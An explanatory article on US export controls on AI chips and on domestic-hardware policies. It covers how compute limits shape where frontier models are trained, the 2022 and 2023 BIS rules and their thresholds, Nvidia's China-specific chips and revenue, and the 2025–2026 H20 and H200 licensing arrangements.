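# AI chip export controls and domestic-hardware requirements: how they shape where powerful models are trained

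## How chip supply affects where AI models are trained

Export controls on AI chips are government rules on which foreign buyers may have the processors used in AI data centres. Domestic-hardware requirements are policies by which a government orders or pays companies to build AI systems on its own country's chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022 and has rewritten the restrictions several times. It also promotes American hardware abroad, while China pushes its companies to use Chinese chips. These policies are based on the view that a country short of compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, will struggle to produce frontier models, the most capable in the world at a given time.

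### What it takes to train a frontier model

To train a language model, a developer passes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) through it and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, a little after each batch. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition, so engineers can count it:

operations = chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic. It falls well short of 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and clusters of thousands of chips often break down.

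The American developer Reflection AI gave unusually full figures for its model Beam in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Pretraining, the first long stage of training, ran for 21.9 days on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, each with a peak speed of 2,250 trillion operations per second. The run averaged 18% of that peak. Only 77% of the calendar time contributed to the finished model, since crashes, restarts, repeated steps and other uses of the cluster took the rest. Multiplying it out:

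6,144 × (2.25 × 10¹⁵) × (0.18 × 0.77) × (1.89 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations

As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per token for each active parameter, meaning each parameter the model uses for a given token. Beam has 23.4 billion active parameters and was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, within 10% of the first figure.

The chips also have to be close together. No single chip can hold a model this size, so each one works on a slice and needs results from the others at every step. In Reflection's cluster, a chip exchanges data with others in its rack at 1.8 terabytes per second, counting both directions. Links between racks run at 400 gigabits per second, about eighteen times slower each way, and the engineers kept the parts of the computation that exchange the most data inside single racks. Six thousand chips scattered among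 small buyers are therefore much less useful for pretraining than six thousand in one hall. Later stages depend less on having the chips close together. Beam's reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the results, used about 10,500 chips for four weeks. Most of them generated attempts, and a minority updated the model.

*EngGPT2* (2026) describes a smaller "sovereign" model that its makers present as independent of foreign AI companies. Its pretraining lasted about 23 days at 21% utilisation, much like Beam's, but used at most 512 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. Its entire training took 5.7 × 10²² operations, about a sixtieth of Beam's pretraining. The difference is almost entirely due to hardware, because Reflection had twelve times as many chips, each with about seven times the peak speed.

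The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, nearly 140 times as many as Beam's pretraining. It puts the cost at $490 million and the electricity at 310 gigawatt-hours, with wide uncertainty because xAI's public statements are vague. On Reflection's cluster, at the same efficiency, that run would take more than eight years. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer who starts later with better chips and methods will overtake them. Finishing in nine months would take close to 70,000 GB300s, so a country cannot make up for a shortage of chips just by training for longer.

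A developer that can't get the newest chips can try to make up for them with a larger number of older ones. In tests on one large model, *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) records 368 trillion operations per second on each H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022, and 1,233 trillion on each GB300. A developer with only H100s therefore needs more than three times as many chips for the same speed, plus the power, buildings and network links to support them. The gap also grows with time. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, so a buyer who starts with the best chips and can't upgrade has half the speed of the newest ones after that time.

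Developers also use chips for experiments, not just final training runs. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A chip shortage therefore prevents a developer from testing some of its ideas, which is harder to see from outside than a smaller model.

### A supply chain with few suppliers

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual argument for controlling compute rather than training data, algorithms, or the models themselves. Compute is detectable because large training runs need buildings full of machines that draw a great deal of power. It is also excludable, because a seller can refuse a buyer, and quantifiable, because the number of operations is a rough proxy for capability. Data and algorithms can be copied freely and have none of these properties to the same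 degree.

Keeping buyers from getting AI chips depends on there being few sellers, and there are very few. American companies dominate chip design. Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, according to Stanford HAI's AI Index (2026). But one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost every leading AI chip.

Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* breaks production into three main inputs: wafers of the most advanced logic circuits, the packaging that joins several pieces of silicon into one unit, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. TSMC supplies the first two. HBM comes mostly from South Korea. An anonymous analysis by closelooknet (2026) puts the Korean share at 88%. This figure is approximate, but the country's dominance is undisputed. The Dutch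 company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits onto silicon.

Epoch AI calculated that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) but only about 12% of its advanced logic. This suggests that packaging and memory, rather than logic, limited how many AI chips the world could make. A government that wants to slow a rival's chip industry can therefore restrict any of several inputs, and memory is one of the scarcest.

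Because there are few suppliers, Washington has few companies to persuade or threaten, but it also needs either the cooperation of Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands or a legal way to regulate companies there.

### How American law reaches a Taiwanese factory

When a Chinese company orders H100s, the chips may go from a factory in Taiwan to a server assembler elsewhere in Asia and then to China without entering the United States. US law still applies to them under the foreign direct product rule. The rule covers foreign-made goods if the manufacturer used specified American technology or software to make them, or made them in a plant whose essential equipment derives from it. TSMC's advanced chips qualify because its plants depend on American tools. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) summarizes the controls as covering advanced chips "produced with U.S. inputs and technology".

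A sale that comes under US law can still go ahead. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, keeps a control list describing the goods that need permission. Advanced AI chips fall under entry 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090. BIS decides which chips to list by their performance, using a score for speed. If a chip is on the list and its destination is one that the rule covers, the seller must apply for an export licence, which is government permission for one sale or a class of sales.

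The outcome then depends largely on how officials review the application. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse it unless the applicant shows a strong reason to approve it, so the rule works as a ban. Under case-by-case review, they may approve the same chip for the same buyer, perhaps with conditions. An administration can switch between these two policies without changing the control list.

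BIS took the same approach to memory in December 2024. According to The Star's *Chip war* (2024), the new rule barred exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China from foreign as well as American factories, so it also applied to Korean producers. That month the Commerce Department also added 140 Chinese semiconductor businesses to its Entity List, which generally cuts a company off from American suppliers.

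These laws all apply at the moment of sale. Ansari points out that the controls then depend on someone being able to verify who uses a chip and for what, detect its diversion through another country, and stop a restricted company from renting equivalent chips over a network or combining many slower ones. The controls themselves provide none of these abilities, and most of the problems with them have come from these gaps.

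Licence requirements can cover AI models as well as chips. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic, an American AI developer, to apply for licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person anywhere. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, recount that Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones and switched the models off for everyone. The episode illustrates why governments restricted chips first. It is easier to identify the buyer and delivery address for a shipment of servers than the millions of people using a model over the internet at once.

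### Refusal, conditional sale and favoured hardware

Governments have used three instruments, and the differences between them matter because they push buyers in different directions.

One option is to refuse to sell the target country the chips. This leaves it with less compute in the short run and gives its own chipmakers a captive market.

Another option is to allow sales under conditions, such as a slower chip, a limit on quantity, a payment to the government or an approved customer. Sellers keep their revenue and buyers have less reason to switch to local products, but buyers also get useful compute. The amount varies widely by chip. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the policy changes they studied could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled Nvidia chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times.

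The remaining instrument is to require or reward the use of one country's hardware. The United States does this abroad by promoting full-stack packages, in which a foreign customer buys chips, data services, models, security and applications as one product. China does it at home by telling companies to buy Chinese hardware. These policies aim to shape demand, and a country can use them whether or not anyone restricts its supply of chips.

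Export controls and domestic-hardware requirements can undercut each other. If Washington offers Chinese companies a slower Nvidia chip to keep them dependent on American technology, and Beijing tells those companies not to buy it, the conditions on the American sale hardly matter. American policy is also unsettled. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, describes a choice between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement of the controls, with a middle path more likely. Two days later, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reported that the US government had begun to escalate, with a new interim rule from BIS and more bills on the way in Congress.

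Officials have given several reasons for these policies. The oldest is to keep advanced AI out of the hands of China's armed forces, which The Star reported as the purpose of the memory rule. A broader reason is to preserve an American lead in AI, on the theory that the lead also brings economic and political power. The export of full-stack packages has a commercial aim, which is to get the rest of the world to build on American technology before it builds on Chinese technology. Safety is a more recent reason. The June 2026 directive on models was ostensibly based on concern about cyberattacks, and some proposals would make chip exports depend on the buyer country's AI safety laws.

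These aims conflict more often than officials admit. A large chip sale to a Chinese cloud company expands commercial reach but probably shortens the American lead. A ban that slows every Chinese developer may do little to hinder a military that needs only a small number of chips. Calling a control a success therefore requires saying which aim it served.

### What to measure, and against what

Export controls and domestic-hardware requirements could mainly affect three things: where the chips are, where developers train models, and how capable the restricted country's models are. These can change independently, though people often treat them as one.

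Analysts usually count AI chips in H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records and production data that 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States since 2022 and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. An earlier Epoch AI count, of computing clusters in May 2025, put the United States at about three-quarters and China at 15%. The methods differ, so the two figures do not show that China's share fell. Both figures for China are also uncertain. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), who used Epoch's cluster data, treat the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because the data include only verified systems and China discloses little.

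Companies can use chips located in other countries. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely, without owning or importing them, probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Data centres abroad can be very large. One at Nusajaya in Malaysia had about 280,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to Epoch AI's list of major data centres, more than twice as many as Alibaba's site at Zhangbei in China.

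Counts of AI training by country often miss where the training physically took place. A chart by Dror Poleg, built on Epoch's database of notable models, shows the United States and China with nearly all frontier training compute, but it assigns each model to the countries associated with it, regardless of where the data centre was. A Chinese model trained on rented chips in Malaysia would count as Chinese. A large stock of chips also does not mean a large amount of frontier training. Epoch AI estimates that the leading American developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

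Capability matters most for nearly all of the stated aims, and chips determine it only loosely. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and that better algorithms reduce the operations needed for a given result about threefold a year, with a range of two to six. Together, these increase effective compute about fifteenfold a year. A country with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good algorithms would then trail by about ten months (log 10 ÷ log 15 ≈ 0.85 of a year). This model is crude, and it leaves out copying from the leader's models, which would shorten the lag. Still, a country could have far fewer chips than the leader and trail by less than a year in capability, so a short lag is weak evidence that the controls have failed.

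It is hard to judge a rule's effect from these measures without a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the rule. If China has 10% of the world's AI compute, the controls changed a great deal if it would otherwise have had 30%, but very little if it would have had 12%. American companies might have bought most of the world's chips anyway, since they had the most money to spend on them. When packaging and memory limit total chip output, as they seem to have done in 2025, a chip that a rule keeps out of China probably goes to another buyer, so the rule may increase American compute as well as reduce China's.

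The other two measures have the same problem. A Chinese company may train in Malaysia because of the controls, or because it has customers there and can get power quickly. Chinese developers may have found more efficient methods because chips were scarce, or they may have found them anyway. If scarcity was the reason, the controls caused some of the progress that people cite against them. Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, so only part of Huawei's growth since then can be a response to American rules. Researchers can compare outcomes with forecasts made before a rule, look at orders that sellers had to cancel, or ask developers what held them back. But AI forecasts have a poor record, and both Nvidia and Chinese developers have an interest in how people judge the controls.

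## The 2022 and 2023 bans on selling AI chips to China

In October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require a licence for sales of the most powerful AI chips to China and told sellers to expect a refusal. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) lists mostly military reasons, including nuclear weapons design, hypersonic missiles, electronic warfare and military planning, but also the surveillance of Chinese citizens. The rule covered the whole country, including civilian businesses such as chatbot companies. BIS argued that sellers cannot easily tell where a product will end up, because China's policy of military-civil fusion removes barriers between civilian research and the armed forces.

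The government also wanted a bigger technological lead. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead of China was no longer enough. The Bureau of Industry and Security described its controls as consistent with Sullivan's policy in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised the rule and answered public comments on it.

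### How Nvidia met the 2022 rule

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it met two conditions at once:

- It could exchange data with other chips, not counting memory, at a total of 600 gigabytes per second or more.
- It had a speed score of 4,800 or more. The score was the chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers.

AI chips typically run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so multiplying speed by bit length gives roughly the same score for both. A chip reaches a score of 4,800 if it performs 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

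The link condition exempted processors that were fast on their own but poorly suited to large training clusters. It also left a large gap, because a chip that exchanged data at 599 gigabytes per second was exempt no matter how fast it calculated.

Nvidia used this gap to make two chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and the H800. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe them as basically identical to the A100 and H100 except for slower links and, in the H800, slower 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need but AI training does not. The main link ran at 400 gigabytes per second on both chips, compared with 600 on the A100 and 900 on the H100. Including the connection to the host computer, the total was about 464 for the A800 and 528 for the H800, both under the limit of 600. The rule also covered chips that a user could program to exceed 600, so Nvidia could not have complied by using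 a software setting that the buyer could reverse.

The more time a training run spent waiting for data to move between chips, the more the slower link hurt it. If chips with full-speed links spend a tenth of each training step exchanging data, that part takes 2.25 times as long on an H800, so the whole step takes 0.9 + 0.225 = 1.125 times as long. A buyer could make up the loss with about an eighth more chips. Under the same assumption, using an A800 in place of an A100 makes the step 5% longer. Engineers can reduce the loss by moving data while the chips are calculating, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly did on a few thousand H800s.

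### The 2023 revision

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that it had learned of uncontrolled chips with "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the controlled ones. It removed the link condition from entry 3A090, the main control on AI chips. BIS said in one reply to commenters that it had kept the condition, but the new text of 3A090 does not include it.

The agency also rewrote the speed score, because companies had complained that nobody agreed on what counted as an operation. They had sent it more than 100 questions before the public briefing that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) held within a week of announcing the original rule. The new score is total processing performance (TPP):

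TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, and the 2 in the formula counts the multiplication and the addition separately. The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. The 2022 text used the longest input or output, which made it unclear how to score a chip that multiplies 8-bit numbers and returns a 32-bit result. A seller adds up TPP for all the processing units on the chip and, if the chip can work at several bit lengths, reports the highest total. Speeds that a chip reaches only by skipping zeros in the data do not count.

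The second new measure is performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

The performance density threshold stops buyers from getting around the controls by replacing one large chip with several small ones. An A100 has a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,992 and an area of 826 square millimetres. If it were cut into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below the 4,800 threshold, but the density would still be 6.0 because the area would shrink in proportion. The revised rule would control all three. The area includes only logic circuits made with modern three-dimensional transistors, so a designer cannot lower the density by adding cheap silicon made with older transistors.

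BIS combined the two measures in a stricter tier, 3A090.a, and a looser one, 3A090.b:

| Tier | TPP | Performance density | Data-centre chips bound for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Notice to BIS and a 25-day review |
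| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Notice to BIS and a 25-day review |

A chip with a TPP of exactly 4,800 reaches the density figure of 5.92 at 811 square millimetres, close to the size of the A100 and H100. In the looser tier, a seller could ship without a licence if BIS raised no objection.

Chips not designed or marketed for data centres were exempt if their TPP was below 4,800. Above that, exporters only had to give notice. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2023) noted that the notice requirement would apply to a small number of high-end gaming chips.

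The revision also closed some routes through other countries. It extended the presumption of denial to all arms-embargoed countries in Country Group D:5 and required a licence for sales anywhere in the world to companies whose headquarters or parent company was in one of those countries. For most other buyers in the newly added countries, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed approval. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) corrected errors in these rules the following April.

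### Five chips under both rules

Nvidia's published speeds are enough to check its main chips against each version:

| Chip | Peak 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Main link (gigabytes per second) | Performance density | Controlled in 2022? | Controlled in 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 624 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
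| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

The A100 only just met both of the 2022 conditions, which suggests that BIS set them to include it. The H800 had more than three times the A100's score but was exempt until the 2023 revision.

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under the 2023 limits. Its TPP is 2,368, and a chip of its density enters the looser tier at 2,400. Chips with a density of at least 3.2 can enter that tier at a lower TPP, but the H20's density is 2.9. Its density is low because it uses the same large piece of silicon as the H100 with much of the arithmetic switched off, and the unused area still counts in the calculation. The 2023 rules dropped the condition on link speed, so Nvidia could give the H20 the H100's full link speed. Neither the 2022 nor the 2023 rules limited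 memory speed, so the H20 was better suited to running finished models than its TPP suggests. It remained exempt until the US government changed its treatment in 2025.

### The gap in chip performance

Del Sozzo and colleagues applied the thresholds to a dataset of 102 Nvidia data-centre chips. The TPP of the fastest, the B300 of 2025, was 3.54 times that of the fastest chip Nvidia could export under the 2022 rule and 23.6 times that of the fastest it could export under the later thresholds. The researchers attribute the later thresholds to a rule of January 2025, but those thresholds date from October 2023.

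The 2022 rule was looser than its figure suggests. The H800 was the best exportable chip in the dataset because BIS changed the rule before Nvidia had a faster chip whose link it could slow. If the link condition had stayed, Nvidia could have sold China a B300 with a slower link, and there would have been no gap in TPP.

The figure of 23.6 probably overstates the difference for training. It implies a TPP of about 56,000 for the B300, which the chip reaches only in 4-bit arithmetic, and developers have generally trained models using more bits per number. At 16 bits, the B300 performs 2,250 trillion operations per second, about 15 times the H20's 148 trillion.

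A buyer can also use more chips. Per dollar of purchase price, the B300 offered 5.16 times as much TPP as the H20, so a Chinese company with a fixed chip budget got about a fifth as much TPP from H20s as the same money would have bought in B300s, before paying for the extra power, buildings and networking. This may be the most useful of the ratios, although Nvidia rarely publishes prices, so the researchers had to piece them together.

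All of these gaps grow if BIS leaves the thresholds alone, because Nvidia's chips keep getting faster while the limit stays at 4,800. A fixed threshold suits Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead better than the older aim of staying a couple of generations ahead. But the calculation assumes the controls work and no company outside their reach sells comparable chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that such a gap would last long. They point to Britain's restrictions on exporting textile machinery, which failed to keep the technology from the United States and continental Europe.

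### Stockpiles and sales

BIS put the 2022 rule into effect in stages over two weeks. It later explained that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers. BIS allowed 30 days before the 2023 revision was to take effect. But on October 23, less than a week after announcing the revision, the government told Nvidia that the licence requirement for its fastest data-centre chips applied immediately.

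The year between the two rules gave buyers much more time than either notice period. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered about $1 billion of A800s for delivery that year, roughly 100,000 chips, and another $4 billion of Nvidia chips for 2024. The October revision came before the second batch was due. Nvidia did not publish unit sales of the A800 or H800, so it is uncertain how many China had when sales stopped. Chinese developers later trained prominent models on H800s. A sales ban affects training with a delay because developers can keep using the chips they already have.

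Nvidia's annual reports show what happened to its revenue from China, including Hong Kong:

| Fiscal year ending in January | Revenue from China | Share of Nvidia's total |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $7.1 billion | 26% |
| 2023 | $5.8 billion | 21% |
| 2024 | $10.3 billion | 17% |
| 2025 | $17.1 billion | 13% |

China's spending on Nvidia products more than doubled, but its share of Nvidia's sales halved. At its old 26% share of the same total, China would have bought about $34 billion of Nvidia products in the year to January 2025, twice what it did buy. The difference cannot all be attributed to the controls, because the figures include gaming chips and American cloud companies were rapidly increasing their orders. Data-centre revenue shows the effect of the 2023 rule more clearly. China accounted for 19% of it in the year to January 2023 and 14% the year after, but only a mid-single-digit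 percentage in the final quarter of that second year, the first full quarter after the rule was revised.

Nvidia's share of the Chinese market also fell, from nearly 95% to 50% in four years, according to a May 2025 statement by its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Huang was arguing against the controls at the time and did not explain how Nvidia defined the market. If the numbers are roughly right, Chinese purchases of AI chips grew a great deal and other suppliers took much of the growth. Revenue figures also do not include chips that reached China illegally, and that trade grew as the legal options narrowed.

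### What happened to American suppliers

In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a staff study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) examined what happens to American suppliers in general when BIS puts one of their Chinese customers on a restricted list, such as the Entity List. They found 732 Chinese organisations on three such lists and used a commercial database to match 92 of them to American suppliers.

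The comparison group was American companies that also exported to China but had no customers on the lists, or none yet. The researchers compared companies of similar size in the same industry, from three years before a listing to three years after it. This removes the effects of industry-wide changes, such as a fall in demand for electronics.

The share-price analysis used 250 listing events between 2010 and 2022, which affected 156 suppliers. The suppliers' shares fell 2.5% relative to what standard stock-market models predicted. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, measures this drop over the twenty days after the announcement. On average, each supplier lost $857 million in market value, and the total loss was $130 billion. In a follow-up study, Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli traced the losses to American mutual funds and found that funds with more exposure to these suppliers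 were more volatile and performed worse.

The suppliers' revenue, profitability and employment also fell relative to the comparison group, but their capital spending did not fall significantly. Banks tightened lending to the suppliers, according to confidential loan records for 331 companies, 71 of which were affected.

Suppliers also pulled back from Chinese companies that were not on any list. They ended these relationships 50% to 75% more often than the comparison group and formed 60% to 68% fewer new ones with Chinese companies. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that the suppliers feared further controls, or feared that an unlisted customer would pass goods to a listed one. Within three years, the suppliers had not made up for these losses with new customers in the United States or allied countries. The listed Chinese companies found new suppliers at home, and their existing suppliers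 outside the United States earned more.

The share-price result is persuasive because prices fell right after the announcements and showed no sign of falling in the ten days before. However, it measures the losses investors expected, not lost sales. The results on company accounts need more caution because, in the main analysis, the researchers counted a listing only if it was also the one that had hurt the supplier's shares most. This excluded 17 of the 156 cases and probably made the damage look somewhat larger. The researchers report similar but noisier results without the exclusion.

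The study's biggest limitation here is that it covers a different policy. The lists it examines name particular companies, most of them in telecommunications, transport and electronics, and nearly all of the events it studies came before the AI chip thresholds existed. The think tank CEPA blurs this distinction in *US China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis*, which attributes the $130 billion loss to "the new controls", although the estimate covers listings since 2010. The article also cites a study that found American controls on dual-use goods led to more high-quality innovation at Chinese technology companies, but that study covers 2007 to 2019, before the chip bans.

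The method would be hard to apply to the chip bans because it needs similar companies that the policy did not affect. The 2022 rule applied to every buyer in China and every maker of leading AI chips that American law could reach, so no company closely similar to Nvidia was unaffected.

Studies of suppliers' finances also provide little evidence about how the bans affected AI training. When an American company loses a Chinese customer, AI developers may not lose any chips, because the customer may have been buying radio parts or may have found another source. Researchers would need to know how many chips each Chinese developer had, what it trained on them and what work it gave up because it had too few. They would also need to compare these developers with similar ones that the bans did not affect, but a nationwide ban leaves none in China.

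### Lost sales and American research

Critics argue that the controls weaken the industry they are supposed to protect, because chip companies that lose sales to China would spend less on research and their lead would shrink. *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from the Washington technology-policy think tank ITIF, makes this case with an economic model in which export controls lead to a complete break with the Chinese market. Its projection assumes an extreme scenario, and the effect on Nvidia up to January 2025 was much milder.

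A commenter on the 2022 rule made the same argument. BIS agreed that trade with China matters but said economic concerns "cannot deter" it from protecting national security. It added that the best policy would combine restrictions with support for American chipmaking, such as the CHIPS Act, which provided over $52 billion. Crosignani and colleagues similarly suggest pairing controls with measures that raise domestic demand for the restricted products.

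Supporters of the controls answer more directly that American chip companies could sell everything they made, in China or elsewhere, because packaging and memory were in short supply. Nvidia's accounts fit this explanation. Its research spending rose from $7.3 billion in the year to January 2023 to $12.9 billion two years later, as its revenue grew almost fivefold. Money was clearly not its main constraint, though it might have spent even more with unrestricted access to China.

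This answer works only for a seller with more orders than it can fill. The critics' argument is much stronger for companies like the suppliers in the New York Fed study, which did not replace their lost customers within three years. It would also become stronger for Nvidia if production caught up with demand, because no other customer would then be waiting to buy the chips it couldn't sell in China.

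## Selling weaker chips to China: the H20 and the H200

Nvidia sold the H20 in China without a licence until April 9, 2025, when the US government told the company it needed one. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth. Officials said Chinese buyers might use such chips in a supercomputer. According to Nvidia's accounts, it had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It also took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and supply contracts that it no longer had a market for.

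The effective ban lasted three months. In July, Nvidia said the government had promised to grant licences, and in August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its rival AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from these Chinese sales. Trump said he had first asked for 20%. The deal's legal basis was weak, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export-control law of 2018 forbids fees for licence applications. Later in August, Nvidia told investors that the government had not published any regulation to implement the payment.

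By then Beijing had become the main obstacle. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia at the end of July to explain alleged security flaws in the H20, and officials discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025.

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much better chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers, and that 25% of the money from those sales would go to the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned the announcement into a rule five weeks later.

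### What the H200 adds

The H200 has the same processor as the H100, which the United States has kept from China since 2022, with larger and faster memory. Nvidia's published specifications allow a comparison with the H20 and with two newer chips, the B300 of 2025 and Rubin, which Nvidia began shipping in 2026:

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Memory (gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
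| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 96 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | 141 |
| B300 | about 56,000 | 8,000 | 288 |
| Rubin | about 140,000 | 22,000 | 288 |

The H200 has 6.7 times the H20's total processing performance (TPP) but only 1.2 times its memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read data from its memory. The B300 has 3.5 times the H200's TPP and 1.7 times its memory bandwidth.

Bandwidth matters so much because a language model produces one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all the model's active parameters from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters, all active and stored at 8 bits each, fills 70 gigabytes. Writing one token for one user takes about 140 billion operations, two for each parameter. An H20 takes 17.5 milliseconds to read the parameters and about half a millisecond to do the arithmetic. An H200 takes 14.6 milliseconds for the reading and 0.07 milliseconds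 for the arithmetic. The user therefore gets at most 57 tokens a second from the H20 and 69 from the H200, even though the H200 calculates nearly seven times as fast.

Operators get more out of a chip by serving many users at once, because one reading of the parameters can then produce a token for each user. But the chip must also keep a record of each conversation's earlier text in memory and reread it at every step. If each record takes 5 gigabytes, an H20 has room for five conversations beside the model and an H200 has room for 14. The H20 can then write about 210 tokens a second in total and the H200 about 480, or 2.3 times as many. Both chips still spend most of their time reading from memory. Arithmetic speed matters more when conversations are short and operators spread a model over many chips.

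Pretraining processes many tokens together and depends much more on arithmetic speed than serving users does, so the H20 is a poor chip for it and the H200 is a good one. Reinforcement learning falls between pretraining and serving, because it includes generating attempts, which is the same work as serving users. The 2023 thresholds ignored memory speed, and the April 2025 order on the H20 partly corrected this.

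### How a sale works under the January 2026 rule

The new rule left the H200 on the control list. For chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, officials would now review applications for China and Macau case by case instead of presuming denial. AMD's MI325X falls just under both limits, with a TPP of roughly 20,900 and a bandwidth of roughly 6,000 gigabytes per second, while the B300 exceeds both.

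*Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, sets out what an applicant must do. An applicant might be Nvidia, seeking to sell 10,000 H200s to a Chinese cloud company.

The seller must report the chip's speed, memory, link bandwidth and peak power, explain any changes to the specifications, and show that the order fits under a volume cap. The combined total processing performance (TPP) of exports to China and Macau must stay below 50% of the TPP that the seller has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. If the cap applies to each product separately, Nvidia must have sold more than 20,000 H200s at home to export 10,000. If it applies to all of Nvidia's chips together, every B300 sold in the United States would make room for nearly two H200s in China, and the cap would barely limit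 exports. Applicants must report American shipments of the particular item, which suggests that the cap applies to each product separately.

Nvidia must also certify that the United States has enough of the chip, that the export will not delay any American customer, and that making chips for China will not use foundry capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for Americans. This is easy to certify for chips already in a warehouse but harder for new production, because high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is scarce and two H200s use almost as much of it as one B300.

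Next, an independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips to confirm their performance. The testing also covers security, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).

The checks on the customer are the longest part. Nvidia has to submit the cloud company's procedures for screening its users and describe the site's physical security. It also has to identify remote users in China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela, and list their addresses and owners. If the customer sells AI as a service, Nvidia must verify that the customer will not secretly transfer model weights (the learned parameters that make up a model) or give banned parties remote access to what it trains on the chips. BIS then decides, and would probably refuse a sale connected to military, intelligence or surveillance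 work.

These checks depend heavily on promises about what a customer will do after delivery, and BIS has few people in China to verify them. Mayer Brown notes that Congress was about to give the agency at least $10 million to enforce the controls on AI chips.

The government collects its 25% separately, through a tariff that Trump proclaimed on January 14. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but they must enter the United States for testing, so the government can tax them as imports before they go to China. This avoids openly taxing exports. If the 10,000 chips had a customs value of $27,000 each, Nvidia would owe $67.5 million.

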